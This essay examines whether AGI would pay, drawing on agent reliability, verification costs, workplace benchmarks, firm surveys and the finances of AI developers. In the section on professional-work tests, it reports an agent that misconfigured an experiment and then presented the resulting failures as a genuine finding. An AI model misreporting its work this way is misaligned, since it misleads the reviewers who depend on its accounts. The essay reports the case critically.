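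Ord's revised conclusion may also be wrong. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish how the risk of failure changes during any one task. For example, an agent might have a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the rest. It would complete about 45% of four-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour tasks. With a single half-life, the success rate would fall from 45% to 4%, so the agent would appear to become more reliable as a task went on. But its failure rate would be constant within each task, and nearly all the long tasks it completed would be the easier kind.

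If tasks differ in this way, one failure suggests that the next attempt will fail too. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's repeated runs, in which a model got the same result on every run of a task 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. In the extreme case, the agent in the example would succeed every time on a quarter of its eight-hour tasks and never on the rest. The firm's best policy would be to try each task once and give the failures to a person. It would pay 23% of the human cost for every attempt and the full human cost for three-quarters of the tasks, for a total of 98% of the cost of having people do all the work.

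The model also assumes that the first four hours of an eight-hour task are no harder than a separate four-hour task. Zhao tested a small version of this assumption by asking two openly available reasoning models to carry out either a given number of steps or twice as many. In all four experiments, accuracy on the first steps was lower when the task was longer. The longer lists of data in the prompt seemed to cause the largest part of the drop. The tasks were artificial, so the size of the effect could be quite different in real work.

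### Verification as the bottleneck

Catalini and colleagues expect checking to become the main limit on what AI is worth. They argue that the cost of having AI do a task falls exponentially as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time. They think this explains why people first adopted AI for chat replies, pictures and a few lines of code, which anyone can judge within seconds. As agents take on longer work with more at stake, people can afford to verify a shrinking share of it.

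They also expect people who can check AI's work to become scarcer. People learn to judge work by doing routine tasks for years, and firms are giving those tasks to AI. Experts are also turning their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them. Both effects would be slow, since today's experts are already trained, but they would make checking more expensive while AI produced more work to check.

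Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to skip the check, which can save a firm money even when errors are harmful. Suppose an AI system gets a task right 95% of the time and checking its work costs 20% of a person's fee for the task. Skipping the check saves the firm money on average if an error would cost it less than four times the fee, because a 5% chance of losing four times the fee is an average loss of 20% of the fee. If customers or the public bear three-quarters of the harm, the firm gains from skipping the check until the total harm from an error reaches 16 times the fee. When the total harm is between four and 16 times the fee, the firm gains but society as a whole loses.

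Catalini and colleagues want the law to make firms bear more of these losses. Some firms would then stop using AI for work they couldn't afford to check. Strict liability would therefore make premise 3 of the showcase argument, that most uses of AGI would not pay, more likely to be true than in a market where firms can pass the harm on to others.

### Ways to make checking cheaper

This argument's weakest assumption is that checking has to take human time. A proof-checking program can verify every step of a mathematical proof written in its language, so people only have to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted. Software developers can run automatic tests on new code. If tests rejected the three failed attempts in the eight-hour example, a person would review only the fourth. The total would fall from 92% to 32% of the human cost, a slightly larger saving than quadrupling the half-life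 would bring.

Tests catch only the problems someone thought to test for. METR found that agents did substantially worse when graders judged their work as a whole. Kwa and colleagues read records of failed attempts and found that newer models adapted to their mistakes much better than older ones, which tended to repeat unsuccessful actions. But agents still struggled where they got no clear feedback, which is also where automatic checks are hardest to write.

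Splitting up the work can also lower the cost. If the eight-hour task divides cleanly into two four-hour halves, and a person checks each half before the next one starts, an error in the second half doesn't waste the first. Each half needs two attempts on average, and each attempt costs 23% of the human cost of that half, so the total falls to 46% of the human cost. This works well for a program made of separate components, but badly for a legal argument or a research plan, where the parts depend on one another and somebody may need most of a day to decide how to divide them.

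A firm could also have one AI system check another. Catalini and colleagues call this a tempting shortcut that gives false confidence, because the systems may share blind spots. A poor checker can still be useful as a first filter, as long as people review the work it approves. If it caught half of the failed attempts in the example and never rejected a good one, people would review 2.5 attempts on average instead of four, and the cost would fall to 62%, not counting the small cost of running the checker.

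People make mistakes too. Ord notes that the people METR timed succeeded only about half the time on tasks of around an hour and a half. They were new to the projects, and experienced staff would presumably have done better, but the example assumes that human work is always right and never needs checking. Suppose instead that people are right 80% of the time and that checking their work adds the same 20%. The employer then pays 120% of the basic human cost per attempt and 150% per correct result. The agent's cost of 92% of the basic human cost is about 61% of that.

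AI errors may still be more expensive to find than human ones. In November 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick described Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as "almost" AGI, defining AGI as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the areas where the model falls behind people no longer involve simple errors or made-up facts, which makes them harder to describe. A reviewer who can't say what kind of error to expect has to read everything closely. Premise 2 could therefore hold even for a system that makes fewer errors than a person.

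However, reliability is improving quickly. Increasing the half-life from four hours to 16 takes 14 months if it doubles every seven months, and about seven months if it grows tenfold a year. METR's researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities they test are getting harder to measure. Once errors are rare, a firm can check a sample. Reviewing one task in ten would reduce the checking cost in the example from 20% to 2% per attempt. Nine-tenths of the remaining errors would get through, which a publisher of product descriptions might accept but a hospital pharmacy wouldn't.

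### Tests on professional work

To test how well agents do ordinary office work, Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart in the organisation's newsletter. Staff judged the results by the standards they apply to human colleagues. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

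Some of the failures were easy to see. For example, Fable 5.1 crammed so much information into a chart that it was hard to read. GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that was more expensive to catch. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, it gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reviewer who read only the write-up could easily have believed this, because finding the error required checking how the agent had set up the experiment.

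A score of 65% doesn't mean the agent saved 65% of the work. If fixing the rest took 35% of the original time, the total cost, including running and checking at the earlier rates, would be 58% of the human cost. But Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have met the easier standards and missed the harder ones. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. Correcting a badly designed experiment can take longer than running a good one from the start.

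The gains come suddenly, when a slightly better agent can take over a task with only occasional checks and a person no longer has to examine and repair everything it makes. Epoch AI dropped one basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the organisation now partly automates that step.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models, including the two that top Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the employee standard. A high benchmark score therefore doesn't guarantee that a firm can use a model's work unchecked. Epoch AI ran both tests and has high standards for its own publications, so a less demanding employer might accept more of the work.

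The Remote Labor Index covers a broader range of jobs, with 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. An agent succeeds only if a paying client would accept its work. A reader commenting on Hong and colleagues' article cited results from the time of GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, in which the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. Substandard work accounted for 45.6% of the failures, and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed files. A client can easily spot a missing file, but may need an expert to recognise substandard work.

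At a 2.5% success rate and 23% of the human cost per attempt, a success would cost about nine times as much as hiring a freelancer, even if the attempts were independent. That figure is for the agents of 2025 and is a poor guide to those of late 2026, which are far more capable. More recent evidence is similar, though less stark. *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (Dunham, June 2026) describes a new benchmark from the data company Scale AI in which agents rarely met professional standards.

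### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars worked in demonstrations well before they were reliable enough to sell. Google started its self-driving project in 2009, and in 2015 one of its cars took a blind man around Austin, Texas, with nobody else on board. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, didn't open driverless rides to the general public until 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area. By early 2026, about ten years after that first ride without a driver, it was selling several hundred thousand driverless rides a week in a handful of American metropolitan areas.

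The cost of checking explains much of the delay. While a safety driver sat in the car, the company paid a full wage to check a machine that was meant to save that wage, and cheaper computers couldn't have changed this. It saved the wage only once the car was reliable enough to run without the safety driver. Retrying doesn't help on the road either, because a car that misjudges a junction may kill somebody, while an agent that writes a faulty program wastes only a few dollars of computing. A 99% success rate would be excellent for most office tasks, but for a taxi it would mean one failed trip in every hundred.

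Waymo made the problem easier by limiting where its cars drive and having remote staff help them. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving AI until 2022, said in October 2025 that self-driving was "nowhere near done". He noted that few cars were in service and thought the remote centres involved more human work than passengers realised. Remote help is still a checking cost, but staff can divide their time among many cars. If one person looks after 20 cars, the labour cost per car is a twentieth of a wage.

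The wait was too long for some investors. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on its driverless taxi company, Cruise, and stopped funding it in December 2024. This fits premise 5 of the showcase argument, that funders leave before a technology pays. But Waymo's owner, Alphabet, had advertising profits and kept funding it, so work on driverless taxis continued after one of its main backers left.

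Office work should not need to wait as long for automation, because people can usually correct a draft before it does any harm. Developers of driverless cars also had a strong reason to delay deployment that many employers lack. When a driverless car hits someone, the company responsible is easy to identify, while an error in an unchecked report may go unnoticed for years.

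## Which work is worth automating, and are firms that use AI seeing a return?

Researchers have estimated how much work AI could do more often than how much would be worth automating. The most detailed estimates of the latter concern computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated that only 23% of the work that vision systems could do, measured by pay, would be cheaper for American firms to automate. Evidence from firms that already use AI is mixed. Workers often find it useful, but in a large survey around the start of 2026, nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's productivity.

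### Computer vision tasks

In the US Labor Department's database of occupations, Svanberg and colleagues found 420 tasks that rely on sight, such as inspecting goods for damage or reading medical scans. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a worker needs to be, then estimated how much data and computing an equally accurate system would need. They added the cost of engineers to the cost of data and computing, and compared the five-year total with what firms pay people to do the task.

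One example is a bakery whose five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera that recognised spoiled food would save about $14,000 a year. But a full system would cost an estimated $1.77 million to build and $243,000 a year to maintain, and even a minimal one would cost $165,000 to build and $123,000 a year to maintain.

| Assumption | Share of vision work worth automating |
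|---|---|
| Each firm builds its own systems | 23% |
| The same, but AI's work is worth twice a person's | 30% |
| The same as the first row, but data and computing are free and engineering is minimal | 49% |
| One system does each task for the whole country | 88% |

If computing were free, about half the work would therefore still not be worth automating, because the fixed cost is divided among too few tasks (F/N in the break-even condition). Even a company with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. Sharing systems solves this problem, but a supplier would first have to persuade thousands of firms to buy. Svanberg and colleagues cite an estimate that sellers of business software may close as few as 20% of their deals.

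The engineering costs for every task come from a single project, which didn't involve images, but varying the cost assumptions one at a time never raised the share above 33%. A more serious problem is that Svanberg and colleagues assumed each firm must train a model further on its own examples. They doubted that better general models would remove this need. They described a manufacturer that wanted to identify its own parts from customers' photos of broken ones, and argued that no outside developer would have enough pictures of those parts. They also expected progress in general models to slow, which now looks wrong. Lack of private data still limits today's systems, but an AGI could presumably learn the parts by reading a catalogue, as a new employee would. The 23% figure is probably too low for late 2026, and the study's main lesson for AGI is that setting up a system can cost more than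 running it.

### Partial or full automation

A firm can also automate part of a task. Li and colleagues built on the vision study by letting each firm choose how accurate a system to pay for. Because each gain in accuracy costs more than the last, the firm does best to stop when the next gain would cost more than it would save in wages.

Suppose a firm pays people $100,000 a year to do a task and can choose among three systems.

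| Share of the work the system does | Yearly cost of the system | Firm's total cost | Cost per firm if 100 firms share the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 80% | $30,000 | $50,000 | $20,300 |
| 95% | $60,000 | $65,000 | $5,600 |
| All of it | $150,000 | $150,000 | $1,500 |

A firm paying for the system alone should automate 80% of the work and keep people for the rest, but full automation is cheapest if 100 firms share the cost.

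Li and colleagues' estimates follow the same pattern. When each firm builds its own systems, they find that automation is cost-effective for 10.8% of vision work, mostly through partial automation. When one system serves the whole economy, the share rises to 99.6%, with full automation accounting for 95.8 percentage points. They conclude that partial automation is often the best long-run outcome, but their figures support this mainly where firms can't share systems. Complexity can also keep people involved. In their model, firms that share systems across an industry automate nearly all the visual work of airport security screeners, who sort images into a few categories, but less than half that of zoologists, who may have to tell apart more than 250 species.

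AGI would probably be closer to the shared case, because a developer can sell access to one model over the internet. Customers would pay a price per task and would not need to pay for extra accuracy. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* models a similar choice, adding the risks of unreliability, legal trouble and a damaged reputation to the price of the AI. In this model, the firm gives the whole task to whichever is cheaper, the AI or the person, unless it insists on keeping someone involved. A small fall in the AI's price can therefore cause an abrupt switch. If AGI's price started above the level at which firms would switch for most tasks, low use in the first years would reveal little about later use.

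### General and specialised systems

Generality could help AGI earn back its cost. A developer that sells one system for thousands of kinds of work can spread the cost of training over all of them, and a firm that has set the system up for one job can use it for the next at little extra cost. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* attributes the gap between what vision systems can do and what they can do profitably to the cost of customising them for each business. A general system should need less customising. MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025) describes an early example: a corporate lawyer whose firm had spent $50,000 on a specialised contract analysis tool, but who preferred to draft with ChatGPT. The report puts the price of such general tools at $20 a month.

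Specialised systems are more economical for large volumes of similar work. Suppose a general system costs $5 a task, and a specialised one costs $1 a task plus $100,000 to set up. The specialised system is cheaper above 25,000 tasks. Firms would then use specialised systems for the biggest routine jobs, and AGI's developer would have to recover its training costs from work that comes in small quantities.

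But a lot of work isn't worth building a specialised system for. Svanberg and colleagues found that the median employee works at a firm that has too little of almost every vision task to justify a purpose-built system. A general system that needs no set-up could do these tasks, and specialised rivals couldn't profitably compete for them.

General systems can also make specialised ones cheaper to build. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. An AGI might write a cheap program for each large job and then do few of the tasks itself. The work would still be automated, so competition from specialised systems is a bigger threat to the AGI developer's revenue than to automation.

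### Whether a superintelligence would be ready for senior jobs

Some of the best-paid work may require more than intelligence. In July 2026 Toby Ord compared a new superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate. It might be the most capable applicant in any field, but only for entry-level jobs. Someone who runs Apple or is a partner in a law firm has tacit knowledge of how the organisation works, and relationships and trust that took years to build. Ord guessed that a superintelligence might need between six months and 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job.

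Ord accepted that the wait could be shorter if copies pooled their experience, if the system learned more from each example than people do, or if developers used simulations or new data from workplaces. But however many copies there are, they can't learn from events that haven't happened yet. A chief executive, for instance, learns from business cycles, which take years.

The argument is most convincing for trust, since clients may want to see a record of good judgement before they hand over a merger or a court case. It is less convincing for rare events, because a person with 30 years of experience has lived through only about three once-a-decade crises, and the next one will be new to them too.

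Ord's argument supports a delay. A brilliant beginner that couldn't yet do senior work would arguably fall short of AGI, in which case the delay comes before AGI. If the system has the skill but clients don't trust it, the delay comes after. Either way, the system could do junior work in the meantime, and its copies could share what each one learned, which spreads the cost of gaining experience much more widely than a firm can when it trains a person.

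### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

In August 2025, news spread that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, a figure from *The GenAI Divide*. Fortune (2025) brought it to a wide audience, writing that about 5% of pilots achieved rapid revenue growth while most had little or no measurable effect on profit. The figure seemed to support premise 3 of the showcase argument, that most uses would not be profitable.

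MIT NANDA found that 60% of organisations had evaluated AI tools built for a specific business task, 20% had reached the pilot stage and 5% had put a tool into production. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours pointed out that 80% of the organisations had therefore never piloted such a tool, and that a quarter of those that had piloted one succeeded. Journalists wrongly described 95% as the failure rate, and so did MIT NANDA itself, which also wrote that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return".

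The standard for success was also high. A tool counted as a success only if users or executives said it had caused a "marked and sustained" improvement in productivity or profit, and according to Wiblin it had to do so within six months. A tool that broke even counted as a failure. The 5% also excludes general chatbots, although workers at more than 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs.

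Even the corrected figure is based on very few companies. Virtualization Review's *MIT report finds most AI business investments fail* (2025) says the researchers held 52 interviews and collected 153 survey responses at four conferences, whereas Fortune had reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. Wiblin infers that the 5% represents two or three companies. If it was three out of 52, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 16%. The success rate among pilots would then be three out of about ten, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 60%.

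There are other reasons to doubt the MIT NANDA report. It puts the share of AI budgets that goes to sales and marketing at 50% in one place and about 70% in another. Both figures come from asking executives to divide an imaginary $100. Wiblin adds that the report's authors were developing AI agent systems of the kind they recommended as the solution.

The 95% claim is too weak to support premise 3, but optimistic figures need the same scrutiny. *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025) compares it with a Wharton report from two months later, in which 75% of enterprises already had a positive return on generative AI. The true rate can hardly have changed that much in two months, so the two reports probably counted different things as a return.

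### What firms report

The best survey evidence comes from Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026). *Firm Data on AI* surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no impact on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three. They answered between November 2025 and January 2026, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, so their answers mostly reflect experience with much weaker models than those of late 2026. The survey also relies on executives' impressions, which may miss small gains.

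*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, a survey of nearly 750 executives, did find gains in labour productivity, with the largest in finance and high-skill services. The two surveys may not conflict. If nine in ten firms saw no change and the rest gained 5%, the average gain would be 0.5%. The smaller survey also links the gains to innovation and demand, and measures them through revenue, so some firms may have gained by selling better products without producing more per hour.

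Reports from autumn 2026 are mixed too. Moore (2026), in *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity*, reported that only 3% of organisations said they had met their goals for productivity and savings from AI. But a firm that hoped to cut costs by 20% and cut them by 8% would be among the other 97%, and might still have made a good investment. A week later, Hale (2026), in *'The progress is real'*, reported Deloitte's finding that some firms were at last seeing a return, though they still didn't know why.

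How firms spend their money may be better evidence of returns than how they rate their own success. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40% of respondents from companies with revenue above $1 billion reported expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. This doesn't prove that agents are profitable, because companies can follow a fashion for a year or two. Fixed costs may still be a serious obstacle for smaller firms, which would explain the difference by size.

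National productivity statistics can't yet show whether firms' use of AI is raising productivity. If the 1.4% gain that executives expect occurred across the economy, it would add a little under half a percentage point to annual productivity growth. That would add up to a lot over decades, but a recession or a data revision can easily change a single year's figure by more. Any gain in the previous three years, when most firms noticed none, would have been even harder to detect.

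### Why workers' gains may not show up in a firm's accounts

Studies of people at work have found larger effects than the surveys of firms. Li and colleagues cite field studies in which partly automating a job made workers substantially more productive. But in an experiment they describe, giving radiologists an AI system's predictions did not always make their diagnoses more accurate. Later work by some of the same researchers found that people gave such predictions too little weight and made less effort when the AI was confident. Letting the AI decide those cases and leaving the rest to people worked better.

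Even a large gain on one task can be small for a whole firm. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Suppose all employees used it that much and did the work they used it for twice as fast. Each would save 1.5 hours, or about 4% of a 40-hour week. If wages made up half the firm's costs, total costs would fall by about 2%, provided that the firm paid for fewer hours or produced more in the same time.

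Saving employees time often neither raises revenue nor cuts costs. An employee who finishes early may spend the time improving the work, or go home. A lawyer may draft contracts twice as fast, but the firm completes no more deals if clients take as long as before to sign them. A procurement executive told MIT NANDA that it was difficult to justify a tool that made a team faster without directly raising revenue or cutting a measurable cost. Wiblin objects that a competently managed firm should be able to profit from more productive workers, just as a delivery company should gain from faster vans. His objection is reasonable, but the delivery company gains only if it has more parcels to deliver or can manage with fewer vans.

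Getting the full benefit may require a firm to reorganise, which can take years. Svanberg and colleagues leave such changes out of their estimates but cite the economic historian Paul David's 1990 work on electricity, where reorganising mattered more in the long run. Many factories at first replaced their steam engine with a large electric motor that drove the same system of shafts and belts. The bigger gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor, because they could arrange the machines to suit the flow of work. Productivity in American factories surged in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first public power stations opened.

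Computers followed a similar pattern. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, has published an article on whether AI has brought this paradox back. One explanation, which economists call the productivity J-curve, is that firms pay for retraining and redesign before they benefit, so measured productivity can dip before it rises.

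AI could pay off after a much shorter delay than electricity did. RIETI notes that many firms pay outside providers for AI instead of buying hardware, so they don't have to rebuild a factory. But RIETI also lists untrained workers and uncertainty about what AI can do as major barriers for firms that had not invested in AI, and paying a provider doesn't remove either barrier.

The J-curve can also serve as an excuse, because a technology that was never going to pay off would produce the same disappointing figures in its early years. Comparing firms is a better test. If the J-curve explanation is right, firms that redesign their work around AI should eventually outperform those that only buy subscriptions for their staff.

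## Can the companies building AI earn back what they spend?

Firms that use AI can gain from it while the companies that supply it lose money. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic nearly broke even on its operations, while OpenAI lost more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue. Cloud companies are spending close to $1 trillion a year, much of it on data centres for AI. On plausible assumptions, earning a normal return on each trillion would take about $600 billion of AI revenue a year, more than five times the current combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI.

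### Where the money comes from

At an event in 2019, a journalist asked Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, how the company would make money. According to Brian Merchant's report for the AI Now Institute, Altman replied that "we have no idea how we may one day generate revenue". He said OpenAI had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to find a way to earn them a return. The audience laughed, but Altman insisted that he believed it. But a rival with an equally capable AGI could ask it the same question. Even if OpenAI's AGI thought of excellent products, investors would gain little if competitors could sell the same products for less.

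Taxpayers funded Apollo, whereas AI developers started with venture capital, money from investors who buy shares in private companies and expect many of those investments to fail. The sums have since grown far larger than venture funds usually handle. Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reports that the company priced its first public share sale in November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range at $70 to $78 as Roadshow Begins* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares, which would raise about $68 billion at the final price of $83.

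Buyers of those shares have little say in how Anthropic balances profit against its other aims. Under the structure described in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake generally chooses a majority of the directors. Shareholders who want a faster return can sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones, but can't easily force the company to change course.

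Large technology firms provide most of the money for data centres. They have mainly used cash from their other businesses, but that cash is running short. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. Free cash flow is the cash left after capital spending, and in the latest quarter it was negative at every company except Microsoft.

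Leases let companies spread the cost, and they work much like debt. Meta is paying for only 20% of two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which should cost $41 billion, and will rent them starting in 2028 and 2029. AI developers also sign long contracts for computing. Some are "take-or-pay", meaning the developer must pay for a minimum amount even if it uses less. This gives the cloud company a reason to build and moves part of the risk to the developer.

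The firms that supply AI companies with computing often also supply the money to pay for it. In *Dead Money*, Zitron (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic received more than $217 billion over nine months, most of it from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, and that the two companies make up 70% to 80% of the demand for AI computing. Anthropic's own customers paid it about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so Zitron goes too far in concluding that the apparent boom in demand is largely an illusion. But the arrangement does concentrate the risk, because if Anthropic failed, Google would lose both an investment and a customer that has promised to spend about $121 billion on its cloud.

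### Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts

Anthropic reported its third-quarter results on 2 November in an amended filing for its initial public offering. Revenue was $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and the net loss was $23.3 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), accounting charges made up $21.9 billion of that loss. Most of these charges came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If a $1 billion note converts into shares now worth $3 billion, the company may have to record a $2 billion expense, though it pays out no cash. Most of Anthropic's net loss therefore arose because investors valued the company more highly.

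The operating loss, which leaves out these charges, was $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that it spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones, and recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue. Anthropic's adjusted figure also leaves out the cost of shares given to employees, which raises the profit to $2.5 billion, or 15%. The 8% figure is the better guide for investors, because paying staff in shares reduces other shareholders' stakes.

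OpenAI has not published full accounts, but journalists have seen documents it gave to investors. Dina (2026) collects the main figures in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, and the table compares them with Anthropic's.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
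| Adjusted operating result | profit of $2.5 billion | loss of $10.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |

OpenAI's adjusted loss leaves out another $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. With that pay included, OpenAI lost about $1.35 for every dollar of revenue. Its adjusted margin improved from −150% in the second quarter because revenue grew faster than costs. The two companies' revenues aren't exactly comparable, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them. But this can't account for the difference between Anthropic's $2.5 billion profit and OpenAI's $10.9 billion loss.

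Forecasts of annual revenue need particular caution. In October OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that this was $20 billion less than the company had told investors a month before. Four times OpenAI's third-quarter revenue is $40 billion, which slightly underestimates its annualised revenue because the company was growing throughout the quarter.

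Anthropic's results show that a leading developer can roughly cover its operating costs from sales, including the cost of developing new models. This is evidence against the idea that advanced AI must depend on outside money until AGI arrives. It is less clear whether Anthropic can pay for what it has promised to buy next. Its commitments total $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $447.5 billion of that falls before the end of 2030, an average of roughly $105 billion a year, compared with current revenue of about $68 billion a year.

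The first payments are only slightly more manageable. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than its revenue would be if sales stopped growing. It could avoid some of the later spending, because about $213.8 billion of the commitments include a right to cancel or depend on conditions that haven't yet been met. But the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts without a fixed price.

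Anthropic also had $146.6 billion available in cash, short-term investments and a credit line at the end of September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It could therefore survive a bad year, but with several years of flat revenue it would have to cancel contracts or raise more money.

### The size of the build-out

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald estimates that they plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. According to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, the research firm TrendForce expects these four companies, Oracle and four Chinese companies to spend a total of $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027.

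Not all of this spending is for AI. About a third of Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter, for example, was outside its cloud business.

The four American companies plan to spend the equivalent of a little over 2% of US economic output in 2026, although they are building some of their data centres abroad. By rough estimates, that is a larger share than the 1% or so that American telecoms companies invested at the peak of the internet boom in 2000, but smaller than the 7% or so that British railway investment reached in 1847, during the railway mania.

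Railway track and embankments last for decades, which was a big advantage for investors because a railway that filled up slowly could still earn money 30 years later. But AI chips have to earn back their cost soon after installation. Google told investors that about 65% of its technical spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. The rest went on data centres, with lives of seven to 40 years.

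### How much revenue the build-out needs

The revenue that a given amount of capital needs depends on three other things. Investors want a yearly return, r, on their capital, K. The owners also have to replace a share of the equipment each year as it wears out or becomes obsolete, which is the depreciation rate, d. Together these cost K(r + d) a year. The money has to come from the margin, m, which is the share of revenue left after paying for everything else, such as staff and electricity. The required revenue, R, is therefore

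R = K(r + d)/m

With $1 trillion of capital, a 10% return, 20% depreciation and a 50% margin, the required revenue is $1 trillion × 0.30/0.50, or $600 billion a year. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case, for $1 trillion of capital | r | d | m | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 20% | 50% | $600 billion |
| Investors only get their money back | 0% | 20% | 50% | $400 billion |
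| Equipment lasts ten years | 10% | 10% | 50% | $400 billion |
| Equipment lasts three years | 10% | 33% | 50% | $867 billion |
| Competition halves the margin | 10% | 20% | 25% | $1,200 billion |

The 20% depreciation rate implies that everything lasts five years, which is more pessimistic than Google's accounts. Google's mix of equipment and buildings implies a rate of about 12% to 16%, which would put the required revenue at $440–520 billion. Its servers could become obsolete sooner than it expects, but rents on Nvidia's older Hopper chips have doubled, which suggests that chips have held their value well so far.

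Idle equipment raises the revenue that the rest must earn. If a third of the equipment is idle, the other two-thirds has to earn 50% more to give investors the same return. Zitron estimates that $200–300 billion of the chips Nvidia has sold since 2022 are in warehouses or in data centres waiting for power, and cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that more than half the AI servers sold between 2026 and 2028 might have nowhere to plug in. A shortage of electricity explains the idle chips better than weak demand, which is Zitron's explanation, because weak demand would push chip rents down. In either case, investors lose money while the chips are unused.

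Anthropic and OpenAI together had about $27 billion of revenue in the third quarter, a rate of $108 billion a year. That is 18% of the $600 billion in the starting case, and about a quarter of the $400 billion investors would need to break even. The true gap is smaller, because other companies sell AI too, and because Google and Meta use some of their chips to improve search and advertising. OpenAI's and Anthropic's payments for cloud computing don't count toward the total, because that money comes from their own customers and investors.

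Growth could close this gap quickly. The two companies' combined revenue rose by 48% between the second and third quarters. At that pace it would reach $600 billion a year in a little over a year, and at half that pace in about two years. But the required revenue is rising too. If the nine cloud companies spend about $2.5 trillion over 2026 and 2027, all of it on AI, the required revenue under the starting assumptions would be $1.5 trillion a year. At half the current growth rate, the two companies would take about three years to reach that level, and the cloud companies would have spent more by then.

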